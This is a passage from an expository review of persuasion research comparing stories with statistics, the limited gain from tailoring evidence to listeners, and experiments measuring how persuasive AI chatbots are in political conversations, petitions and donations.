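The explanations conflict most clearly over personal involvement. The mother's own daughter will receive the vaccine, so the elaboration likelihood model implies that the mother will think hard and respond to the trial figures. Freling and colleagues' emotional-engagement rule implies that the same personal stake makes a story more suitable for her. Her absorption in a story may depend very little on that stake. Green and Appel cite Slater and Rouner's suggestion that personal relevance matters less for stories than for other messages, because people easily become absorbed in stories about lives quite unlike their own.

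Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus's experiments on close and distant issues partly support the emotional-engagement rule. But involvement might make the mother read the trial figures more carefully and also make the boy's story matter more to her, so both effects could be real and partly cancel out. A persuader would then need to know which effect is stronger in her, and the theories do not settle that.

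### Numeracy, enjoyment of thinking and culture

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. A statistic's content can hardly persuade people who can't follow it. To understand the trial figures, the mother has to notice that 12 children in 20,000 fell seriously ill in each group, so the vaccine made no visible difference. If she notices only the 12 vaccinated children, the statistic may frighten her. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* reports that numeracy varies widely, and that even highly educated people struggle with numerical information when making decisions.

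Numerate listeners may still resist figures they dislike. Several studies found that highly numerate people were more prone to motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether it supports what they already think, perhaps because they used their skill to find faults in unwelcome data. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* did not replicate this. Its more numerate participants were less biased overall, and numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes swayed their judgements. So it is unclear whether the trial figures would work well on a numerate opponent of vaccines.

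Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, is a poor reason for a chatbot to give someone statistics instead of a story. Green and Brock found almost no relationship between this trait and absorption in the mall story (r = .09, among 274 students), and later studies in Green and Appel's review found that people who enjoy thinking were more absorbed. In one of those studies, they were more absorbed in a printed story but less absorbed in a film. The result for print is more relevant to chatbots, which mostly write.

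A high need for affect is a better-supported sign that someone will respond to stories. Appel and Richter found that it predicted how absorbed people became, and that absorption increased the effect of an emotional story compared with a less emotional one. This finding can help a persuader choose between two stories, but choosing between a story and statistics also requires knowing how the same people respond to statistics. Much of the research on absorption did not give participants statistics to read.

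The effect of culture is even harder to determine. The comparison of Dutch and French brochures measured how often writers use each type of evidence. Writers may follow national habits that do not work especially well, so frequency is a poor measure of persuasiveness. A proper test would use the same story and the same statistics in both countries, randomly assign readers to one or the other, and make sure that translation did not weaken either. Without such tests, a chatbot that guessed a reader's nationality and changed its evidence accordingly could easily be acting on a stereotype.

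### Respect across a moral disagreement

If stories reduce the urge to argue back, they should be most useful with people who disagree. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, examined such disagreements among Americans in 15 studies. In one study, 177 participants read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal and guns. Some of these opponents based their views on personal experience, such as losing a job to new coal regulations, and others on facts they had read. Participants rated the opponents with personal experience as more rational (4.78 versus 4.13) and respected them more (4.90 versus 4.46).

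Kubin and colleagues then tested this in conversations on the street. A research assistant posing as a passer-by talked about guns with 153 people in North Carolina, always taking the other side and supporting it with either experiences or facts. Coders who did not know the purpose of each conversation's script rated the participants' responses. Participants again treated the opponent with personal experience as more rational and showed more respect. In a representative sample of 1,565 people, who read real statistics and real experiences, the advantage of experiences in perceived rationality was smaller but still clear, at 4.13 to 3.79.

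Some experiences earned more respect than others. In a study of gun policy, respect for an opponent averaged 5.34 when the opponent had suffered or faced harm, 4.55 when the experience was harmless, such as a safety course, and 3.95 when the opponent relied on facts. Opponents who described an irrelevant misfortune, such as a bankruptcy, earned no more respect than those who relied on facts. Respect also fell as the harm became less personal, from 5.08 when the opponent had suffered it to 4.66 when a friend or relative had, and 4.21 when the opponent had only read about the victim. A chatbot has no experiences of its own, so its honest stories are most like the last case.

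Listeners can respect a speaker without agreeing with the claim. A supporter of gun rights could respect a father whose daughter was hit by a stray bullet, find his view understandable, and still vote as before. Kubin and colleagues deliberately left persuasion aside because they considered moral convictions very hard to change. Respect may make a longer conversation possible, which may lead to persuasion, but these results do not establish that.

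Even the effect on the speaker's reputation depends on the setting. When Clark and colleagues showed 235 students the advice about opening a bank account, the speaker who used statistics seemed more competent (3.65 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), and the one who told a story seemed slightly warmer (3.80 versus 3.70). But nobody in that conversation was defending a moral position, and people may accept a customer-satisfaction figure from a colleague yet suspect an opponent in an argument about guns of picking convenient figures.

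### Stories that correct false beliefs

Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, tested more directly whether stories change beliefs that people are reluctant to give up. They registered their analysis plans in advance and ran three experiments on correcting misinformation, with 2,279 participants in total. Each correction came as either a story or plain facts, with the same relevant information in both. Some participants answered questions almost immediately and others two days later.

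The first experiment, with 770 people, used invented news reports, including one that blamed arson for a wildfire. The correction either stated that investigators had traced the fire to a rotten power pole, or told the story of a fire chief who inspected the scene and found the pole. Both versions greatly reduced people's reliance on the arson claim, and neither did better. Ecker and colleagues calculated that the results were 12 to 18 times as likely if the format made no difference as if it did.

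A news report is already a kind of story, so a factual correction to one might have had some of the same structure. The second experiment, with 776 people, therefore used common myths, including the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. In the story version, a scientist drank a broth full of bacteria to prove that they cause ulcers. Again, the format made no difference to how much people changed their beliefs.

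The third experiment was the fairest test of whether stories overcome resistance. All 733 participants identified as conservative, and they were given corrections of two claims likely to appeal to them: that everyone should eat red meat, and that children of gay parents have more mental health problems. The factual correction about red meat gave the health evidence directly, while in the story version a meat-lover whose daughter had pleaded for a change of diet presented it. Both formats changed beliefs by about the same amount. The story format did slightly worse on one measure taken after two days, but Ecker and colleagues give this little weight because people had rated the factual versions as somewhat more informative beforehand.

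These results count against using a story to persuade opponents just because it is a story. They do not rule out that some stories work better, or that stories work better with some opponents, since the experiment with conservatives used only two myths. Green and Appel describe a study of Black Americans in which a story about a woman who came to support the COVID-19 vaccine after first distrusting it worked better than a story that was favourable from the start. Perhaps sceptical listeners respond to a character who shares their doubts, and neither the fire chief nor the scientist did.

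The corrections also differ from most comparisons of stories with statistics because the story version kept the facts. The doctor's choice is harder because a story about one boy leaves out the 20,000 children. If storytelling adds nothing when the information is the same, the doctor needs some other reason to leave out the figures.

### Why rules about listeners are hard to confirm

Testing whether the better kind of evidence depends on the listener takes many more participants than testing which kind is more persuasive overall. Suppose half the participants are numerate, and researchers want to know whether the gap between stories and statistics is different for them. They have to estimate the gap separately in each half, and the errors in both estimates affect the answer. They need about four times as many participants to measure this difference as precisely as a single overall gap. By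 Funder and Ozer's figures, 1,500 people are barely enough to tell an r of .05 from zero, so a listener difference of comparable size would take about 6,000. Many published claims about listener differences come from samples of a few hundred, so it is not surprising that some fail to replicate.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) examined 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to use a story. The average difference between the better and worse option was typically about r = .10. The paper also reported prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of the next similar study is likely to fall. Even when an average is reliably above zero, individual results can fall on both sides of zero. For example, if stories lead by .08 on average and the prediction interval runs from −.15 to .31 (invented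 numbers), a campaigner who chooses a story may still have picked the worse option.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found that these intervals usually included both positive and negative values, even after accounting for several conditions that were supposed to make one option better. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a short list of rules. But a meta-analysis usually groups whole studies, for example by topic or type of participant, so it can miss patterns among the individuals within them. Someone who knew a particular listener well might still be able to choose better.

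### What a persuader can learn from a conversation

Some of the relevant facts about a listener come out quickly in ordinary conversation. If the mother says that she doesn't trust drug companies, the doctor learns that she disagrees and roughly why. If she says that she keeps meaning to book an appointment, her beliefs probably aren't the obstacle. She will almost certainly mention her daughter, which reveals her personal stake, but the theories conflict on how to use that information.

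Personality is harder to judge. Clark and colleagues measured need for cognition with an 18-item questionnaire and need for affect with a 10-item one, and few people would answer either in the middle of a chat. Someone's vocabulary or questions might hint at these traits. Education doesn't predict numeracy well, so a persuader would learn more by giving the mother the trial figures and asking how she interprets them.

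People's answers about which kind of evidence they find convincing can mislead. When Kubin and colleagues asked 251 people what would make them respect an opponent's moral view, 56 percent mentioned facts and statistics and 21 percent personal experience, but the later studies found that personal experience earned more respect. *How to Communicate Food Safety after Radiological Contamination* notes that people in several studies rated numerical messages as more persuasive and credible, though they may not have changed their minds. Clark and colleagues asked people whether they preferred stories or statistics, and found that these preferences had no consistent effect on how people saw the speaker.

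A listener's reaction to the first attempt may be more useful. Krenz (2025), in *I Do Not Buy Your Story*, cites research in which the story format itself made some consumers suspect manipulation and become more sceptical. If a listener asks why the doctor is telling her about this boy, another story would probably be a mistake. Silence is harder to interpret, especially in a text chat, where an absorbed reader looks the same as one who has left.

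## What counts as adapting evidence, and how much it could gain

If the doctor notices that the mother distrusts stories and switches to the trial figures, the doctor has adapted the evidence to her. The same switch is harder to interpret in an AI system, because a language model can tell a story for reasons unrelated to the reader. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for many persuasive messages and finds that it uses mostly stories when the topic is illness and mostly figures when the topic is tax. The chatbot could be following the emotional-engagement rule, but there are more ordinary explanations.

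### Five explanations for a style

At least five things could determine which kind of evidence a model uses:

- A fixed style: the model uses the same kind of evidence, or the same mixture, on every topic and with every listener.
- A copied style: the model reproduces the way people usually write about the topic.
- An ordered style: the prompt tells the model what kind of evidence to use.
- A reinforced style: training on persuasion made the model more likely to use whatever had moved people before.
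- A predicted style: the model uses a story or a statistic because it predicts that this listener will respond to it more than to the alternative.

An AI system's choice of style is strategic only if it is based on a prediction of what will persuade the reader. Copying, instructions and reinforcement can also make a system adapt its style to the topic or the reader without any such prediction.

The illness and tax messages are evidence against a fixed style if there are enough of them. A model that puts a story in 45 percent of its messages on any topic could easily, by luck, put stories in six of ten illness messages and three of ten tax messages. Luck is no longer a believable explanation if it puts stories in 70 of 100 illness messages and 20 of 100 tax messages (invented numbers).

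The next explanation to test is probably that the model copies how people usually write about each topic. People often describe patients when they write about illness and give percentages when they write about tax, and language models learn from a great deal of such writing. The researcher can ask the same model for neutral summaries of both topics. If the summaries use stories and figures in the same proportions as the persuasive texts, the model probably writes that way by default.

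An instruction from the company running the chatbot could produce the same pattern. To tell an instructed style from a copied one, the researcher needs to control the prompt and remove or reverse the instruction. A copied habit should remain after the instruction is removed. If the model starts telling stories about tax as soon as it is instructed to, the prompt is determining the style.

Reinforcement still affects the model's style when the prompt contains no instruction about evidence. Comparing the model's responses to identical prompts before and after persuasion training would show this effect. If stories about illness rise from 40 to 70 in 100, the training caused the rise, but not necessarily because stories persuaded people. A model trained to imitate persuasive conversations, as some of Hackenburg and colleagues' models were, could pick up any habit those conversations share, including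 useless ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen conversations from the same collection would help show how much of the change came from selecting the persuasive ones.

Reinforced and predicted styles are the hardest to tell apart. Training could give a model a reflex to tell stories whenever the topic is illness, whoever the listener is. So the researcher should keep the topic, the prompt and the model the same and change only the information about the listener. If the model switches to figures for a nurse who says the patients in health leaflets always sound made up, it is responding to more than the topic. But it may only be doing what the nurse seemed to ask for, or following another reflex learned in training.

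Better evidence would come from information that contradicts the usual pattern and contains no request. For example, the researcher could give the model a record showing that a reader changed their mind on three earlier tax questions after reading about a single family, and never after reading figures. If the model then tells this reader a story about tax when asked to persuade, but quotes figures when asked only to inform, the most plausible explanation is that it predicted how the reader would respond.

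A persuader's success depends on whether the style suits the reader, however the persuader chose it. A copied habit that suits most readers works as well as prediction until circumstances change. A persuader who predicts can then switch styles, while one who follows a habit keeps using a style that no longer works.

### The gain from adaptation

The gain from adaptation is the amount that perfect choice adds to the best result a persuader could get without choosing. To calculate it, take the most effective style in each context and average those effects over all the contexts the persuader meets. Then subtract the average effect of the single style that does best when the persuader uses it everywhere. A context can be a topic, a type of listener or a combination of the two. In symbols:

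G = Σ p(c) · max e(s, c) − max Σ p(c) · e(s, c)

Here p(c) is the share of conversations in context c, and e(s, c) is the effect of style s in that context. Each "max" is the highest value across all styles. In the first term the persuader can pick a different style for each context, while in the second they have to use the same style in every context.

This gain is zero unless the best style changes between contexts. Call the best single style across all contexts the default. The best style in each context does at least as well as the default, because the default is one of the options. The total gain is therefore zero if the default is best, or tied for best, in every context, and positive otherwise. Suppose statistics move people 12 points on health and 3 on tax, while stories move them 9 and 1. People move much further on health than on tax, but statistics work better on both, so adapting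 gains nothing.

Now suppose statistics move people 8 points on every topic, while stories move them 10 points on emotional topics and 6 on others. These numbers are also invented. The table gives the average effect for a persuader who often argues about emotional topics and for one who rarely does.

| Share of topics that are emotional | Always statistics | Always stories | Best style every time | Gain |
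|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| A fifth | 8 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |

Even when half the topics are emotional, choosing the better style for every topic adds only 1 point on average. It adds 2 points on the emotional topics and nothing on the rest, where the default style is already the better one.

When two styles are available, the gain is half the difference between the average size of the lead, whichever style has it, and the size of the average lead, where leads in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, one style always leads by 2 points. If half the topics are emotional, the average lead is zero and the gain is 1 point. If a fifth are emotional, statistics lead by 1.2 points on average and the gain is half of 0.8, or 0.4 points. For leads of a given size, the gain is largest when the average lead is zero, and Xu's meta-analysis found an average difference between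 stories and statistics close to zero. But it does not show how large the real leads are in each setting, and if they are all tiny, the gain is too.

A persuader who can combine stories with statistics has less to gain from choosing between them. If a mixture moved people 9 points on every topic, the persuader would use it by default, and always picking the best option for each topic would add only 0.5 points if half the topics were emotional and 0.2 points if a fifth were.

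### The cost of choosing wrongly

Real persuaders sometimes misjudge whether a topic is emotional. Suppose 20 of 100 topics are emotional, and a persuader judges each kind correctly 80 percent of the time. They switch to stories on 16 of the emotional topics and gain 2 points on each, but they also switch on 16 of the other 80 and lose 2 points on each. Their average effect is therefore 8 points, the same as if they had always used statistics. The average falls to 7.8 points with 70 percent accuracy and rises to 8.2 with 90 percent.

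The threshold is this high because always using statistics is already the right choice on 80 out of 100 topics. If half the topics were emotional, choosing correctly more than half the time would help.

A cautious persuader can do better by switching only in clear cases. A right switch gains as much here as a wrong one loses, so switching helps overall if more than half of the switches are right. Someone who told stories on just five of the emotional topics, and on one other topic by mistake, would gain only 0.08 points on average.

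Chance errors can also make researchers overestimate the gain. For example, two styles might work equally well everywhere, and an experiment might measure each one in many contexts with a standard error of 1 point (the typical size of a chance error). If the researchers pick the higher-scoring style in each context and average those scores, they will find an apparent gain of about 0.56 points, although the real gain is zero. They can avoid this by using one group of people to choose the styles and another to measure the effects.

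### How much the best argument varies

In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) found that political arguments varied a great deal in how well they persuaded the British public, but the type of argument predicted only a little of that variation. They took 12 policy issues, such as a sugar tax and overseas aid, and 14 types of argument, including appeals to expertise, comparisons with other countries, metaphors and personal attacks. For each issue they prepared one argument of each type in favour of the policy and one against, for a total of 336, many of them adapted from speeches in Parliament. In 13,268 comparisons, 3,317 people read a pair of arguments and picked the more persuasive one.

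Appeals to expertise were the most persuasive on average, although the probability that they really are the strongest of the 14 types was only 0.53. Personal attacks and metaphors were clearly the weakest. Persuasiveness varied far more among arguments of the same type than it did between the other types. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments in the experiment when they supported a sugar tax or nationalising the railways, but among the weakest when they supported wider surveillance powers.

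None of the 14 types of argument was a personal story, because Blumenau and Lauderdale found it too difficult to write one for every issue. Arguments about costs and benefits often contained figures, such as the number of children fed by British aid, and did fairly well. But the share of words about numbers and quantities had no clear effect across the 336 arguments. Of the seven features the researchers measured this way, including emotional language, only length clearly mattered, and longer arguments did somewhat better.

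Adapting the type of argument to the issue could exploit only part of this variation. A weak argument may be the wrong type for its issue, or it may be poorly made. Blumenau and Lauderdale partly separated these explanations by checking whether a type that worked well in favour of a policy also worked well against it, since the two arguments had different wording and opposite conclusions. The correlation was 0.44, so some types seem to suit some issues. Part of that correlation may come from types that are weak on every issue, such as personal attacks, because the calculation does not appear to remove each type's average strength.

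Listeners mostly agreed about which arguments were strong. The correlation was 0.94 between people with and without degrees, and 0.88 between men and women. It fell to 0.66 between people under 35 and people of 55 or over, and to 0.46 between Conservative and Labour voters. If this holds for evidence styles too, a persuader would learn more about which style to use from a listener's party than from their education.

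People's opinions about what is persuasive can be wrong, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran another experiment with 6,600 new participants. Some read the strongest arguments for a policy and the weakest against it, while others read the weakest for it and the strongest against. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group, and the gap exceeded 10 points on five other issues. Choosing good arguments can therefore matter a lot. But they had found these arguments by testing them, and a rule based on argument type would have missed many of them.

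### Rules that expire

Even a rule that works now may not work in the next election. In a 2024 article, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues examined 617 video adverts that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the United States had tested on more than 500,000 people. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* later corrected the article's figures. In 2018 the average advert raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the true effects had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1.4 points. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 in the presidential race, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. Adverts that are 50% more persuasive than average are therefore fairly common.

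Research assistants coded the adverts for features that theorists and campaign professionals consider important, such as new facts, testimonials and attempts to arouse anger. Together, the main features accounted for 32 percent of the variation in the adverts' effects on vote choice in 2018, 39 percent in the lower races of 2020, and none in that year's presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a small share. A third or more does not seem so small, but a campaign could use the pattern only if it lasted, and the features that were associated with stronger adverts in 2018 were not in 2020.

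Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing adverts during each campaign, and their simulations suggest spending 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on testing. Most of the benefit of testing would not count as a gain from adaptation, because the formula measures only what adaptation adds to the best default. A campaign that tests ten adverts and shows everyone the winner has found a better default.

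### Whether persuaders can predict what works

Experience seems to help campaign professionals surprisingly little in predicting which messages will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues in an experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and practitioners with more experience or expertise in an issue did no better than their colleagues.

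In the invented example, a persuader with accuracy this low, say 55 percent, would gain 0.1 points by choosing between stories and statistics when half the topics are emotional, and lose 0.5 points when a fifth are. The comparison is rough, because recognising an emotional topic is probably easier than ranking finished messages about the same issue. But recognising emotional topics helps only if stories work better on them, and the meta-analyses cast doubt on that.

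Forecasters did somewhat better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. A persuader who overestimates every message equally will still pick the same one, but a persuader who exaggerates the differences between listeners will switch messages too often.

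### A direct measurement

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues came close to measuring the gain directly in experiments that MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, to learn which adverts persuaded which people. Then they assigned over 5,000 others to a control group, a randomly chosen advert, the best advert overall, or an advert that a statistical model had selected using one to four of the viewer's characteristics. Because they used one group to choose adverts and another to measure the effects, chance results in the first group could not inflate the gain.

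Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. If the best advert shifted support by 3 points, targeting would add another 2.1 points. Targeting by more characteristics brought no further benefit. In principle, finer distinctions between listeners can only increase the gain from choosing perfectly, but they also leave fewer people of each type to learn from. The advantage differed considerably between the two issues, and was smaller still in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. The adverts also differed in much more than their evidence, so it is unclear how much of the advantage a persuader could get by switching only between stories and statistics.

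Other research found less reason to tailor messages. A London School of Economics analysis of British climate messages (LSE, 2025) concluded that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals that resonate with most people. For messages written by AI, neither *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* nor *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that tailoring clearly beat a single generic message. This may be because one message was the best available for nearly everyone, leaving little to gain from tailoring, or because different people needed different messages and the model chose the wrong ones.

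## What happens when AI systems argue with facts or with stories

There is fairly clear evidence that, in political conversations, an AI system that uses one style with everyone persuades better with facts than with stories. This gives a baseline for judging whether it could gain by choosing between them. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, more than three times as many participants as in Xu's meta-analysis of stories and statistics. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. The models were most persuasive when the prompt told them to use facts. Telling them to use stories worked no better than simply telling them to be persuasive.

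### Eight prompts compared

There were five prompts besides the basic, information and storytelling ones. The "norms" prompt told the model to stress that other people agree, and "moral reframing" told it to connect the issue to the listener's values. "Deep canvassing" told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing. "Debate" told it to use many kinds of argument at once, as a professional advocate might. The "mega" prompt described all six specific strategies and let the model mix and switch between them.

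The table shows how each prompt compared with the basic one, in points on the 100-point opinion scale. The last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used the most advanced models.

| Prompt | Effect against the basic prompt, all experiments | Effect against the basic prompt, third experiment | Fact-checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
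| Mega | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Every prompt shifted opinions. The basic prompt moved people 8.34 points, and the information prompt moved them 10.60, or 27 percent further. Storytelling moved them about as far as the basic prompt did. The information prompt moved people further than storytelling in all four separate sets of conversations in the experiments, by between 1.7 and 3.6 points.

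The two prompts differ in emotional tone and amount of information as well as in evidence style, so comparing them is not quite a test of statistics against stories. The information prompt called for a logical case instead of an emotional one, with data, expert opinions, analogies and answers to common misconceptions. The storytelling prompt called for emotional details about someone the model had supposedly met online, along with relevant facts. If the doctor followed these instructions, the mother would hear the trial figures and several other reasons under the information prompt. Under the storytelling prompt, she would hear about the boy, with perhaps a figure or two.

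Research on human persuaders gives two reasons to expect facts to persuade better than stories in these experiments. The experiments measured attitudes towards policies, and Zebregs and colleagues had found that statistics influence attitudes more than stories do. Most of the policies were also remote from the listener's own life, and Freling and colleagues' emotional-engagement rule favours statistics for such issues. Even the health issues were questions of public policy, such as whether Britain should pay for expensive drugs that may slow Alzheimer's disease, rather than personal decisions, such as whether to vaccinate a daughter.

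The stories may also have been poor. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that storytelling might be less persuasive coming from an AI, for example if people think an AI has little empathy. They limit their conclusion to these strategies as these models carried them out.

### Why more facts persuaded more

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the result to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used a language model to count 466,769 claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The same explanation fits the differences between models. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 made about 22 claims per conversation under the information prompt and 8 under the others, and its effect was 15.5 points under the information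 prompt and 10.5 under the others.

The number of claims fits some of the results poorly, though. The norms and mega prompts produced nearly the same number of claims in the third experiment, yet their effects differed by almost 3 points. Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation under the information prompt, far more than GPT-4.5, but moved people only 11.8 points. The researchers also randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so anything else the information prompt changed could have contributed to its effect.

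Counting checkable claims also makes a story look less informative than it may seem to a listener. Someone could look up whether twelve of 20,000 vaccinated children fell seriously ill, but not whether an unnamed boy got back on his bicycle the next morning. A mother who hears about the boy may still feel she has learned something.

A later set of experiments came closer to testing information density directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems, using the information strategy, still beat the debaters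 by 4.6 points.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. So the researchers made some of the AI systems write about as little and as slowly as the debaters. These restricted systems made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage disappeared. They tied with debaters who had been coached with the same AI that had beaten them.

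This shows that the AI systems' advantage depended on writing a lot quickly. It is less clear that the number of claims mattered, because the restriction also cut everything else the AI could write, and a limit of about 50 words leaves little room for a story. The results for the coached debaters also cast doubt on the claim count as an explanation. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better.

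Hackenburg and colleagues consider three ways that making many claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the effect, a long list might simply look like a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. In the last case, a persuader who can make 37 claims has less need to predict which one will work on that listener.

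The human persuaders chose their own style, and in 71 percent of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, which makes it slightly less likely that storytelling had weak results because an AI was doing it. But the humans may have turned to stories when facts were not working. The 71 percent also combines stories with two different approaches.

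Earlier research found no sign that AI is generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of g = 0.02 (margin of error −0.05 to 0.09), where g is almost the same measure as d. Its search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3 to write a single message of under 200 words. If the advantage comes from supplying many facts over a long conversation, a short message by an old model would hardly show it.

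Hölbling and colleagues also observe that the human messages in these studies were typically more vivid and personal, while the AI messages relied more on analysis and information. The models may therefore have favoured facts before anyone told them to, which would make this a fixed or copied style rather than a strategic choice.

### From opinions to actions

Facts no longer had an advantage when researchers measured what people did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for better treatment of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the person visited a separate website and entered their name and email address.

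Conversations with the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. In the first experiment, prompting the AI to give facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But it raised signing by about the same amount as the other prompts did (12 percentage points, compared with 13).

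The second experiment compared eight strategies, with roughly 1,000 people in each group. Facts about the issue were again among the best at changing attitudes, but they raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest gain of the eight. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. For the mother in the doctor's office, helping her plan would mean asking which afternoon she is free and whether she knows how to book.

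Across the eight strategies, the effect on attitudes barely predicted the effect on signing (r = 0.18, not distinguishable from zero). Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the first experiment found a correlation of just 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt.

One reason may be that attitudes and actions changed in different people. The conversations mostly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the petition, and mostly produced signatures from people who already supported it. More facts would do little for someone who is already convinced but hasn't got round to signing. This fits the advice from Zebregs and colleagues to choose evidence according to what is holding the listener back.

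Hackenburg and colleagues did not test stories in the petition experiments, so the results do not show that stories are better at producing action. The nearest strategy was emotional activation, which used vivid imagery and asked people to imagine someone else's situation. Its effect on signing fell between the 16.2 points for facts and the 20.6 for commitments. But a vivid appeal about suffering pigs need not contain a story, so we still don't know from this work whether stories keep their usual advantage in changing intentions when AI uses them.

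Another kind of fact worked well when the researchers asked people for money. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

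The researchers prompted the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. "A donation of this size pays for a child's meals for a week" (an invented example) is a fact about the listener's own action, not about how many children are hungry. Dividing evidence into stories and statistics misses this difference, which may affect behaviour more than whether the evidence is a story or a statistic. But the experiment cannot show that these facts caused the AI's success, because every AI conversation used the same strategy. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on arousing emotion, helping them plan and every other mechanism the researchers asked about.

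### When the model may choose

The mega prompt is the closest these experiments come to letting a model choose its evidence freely. It was the second-best prompt for changing attitudes, beating the basic prompt by 1.37 points but trailing the information prompt by 0.92. A campaign that let the model choose would therefore have done worse than one that told it to use facts with everyone, though the gap was 1.8 points in one of the four sets of conversations and only 0.1 in another.

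In the petition experiments, a similar prompt did best. It offered the model seven strategies for getting people to act and raised signing by 23.7 points, clearly more than the 16.2 points for facts about the issue. Its 2.5-point lead over planning is less certain, because the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is about 4 points.

Letting a model choose its strategy looks more attractive when the persuader does not know the best default in advance. Someone who insisted on facts about the issue would have had the best prompt for attitudes but the worst for signatures. The mega prompts, which let the model choose, came second for attitudes and first for signatures. The two mega prompts offered different strategies, so the results do not show how a single policy performs on both outcomes. They do suggest that letting a model choose may protect against a bad default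 even when it cannot beat a good one.

Neither result shows that a model chose its evidence strategically. The 2025 prompt told the model to "mix and match" strategies as well as to switch to whichever was most persuasive. A model could follow the prompt by giving everyone the same blend of facts, stories and moral appeals. Its conversations in the third experiment averaged 12.4 claims, which might mean about 12 claims for everybody, or 22 for half the listeners and a story with 3 claims for the other half.

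The petition experiments have the same ambiguity. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had felt the effect each strategy aimed for, such as emotion or anticipated regret. The mega prompt produced high ratings for nearly all of these effects. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as consistent with the model adapting its techniques during the conversation, but a fixed mixture of techniques could also produce high average ratings. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to record which techniques the model used with each participant and check whether they varied with something about that participant.

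The mega prompt's attitude result also does not rule out a benefit from choosing well, because the model may have told stories to the wrong people. There is faint evidence that the other strategies contributed something. In the third experiment, the mega prompt led to 9.4 fewer claims than the information prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, its effect should have been 2.8 points smaller, but it was only 0.9 points smaller. However, extra claims may matter less once a conversation already contains a dozen.

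Giving the models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. In the first experiment, the personalised models received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Later experiments also used details such as age, education and party. The gain stayed below 1 point with every method of personalisation.

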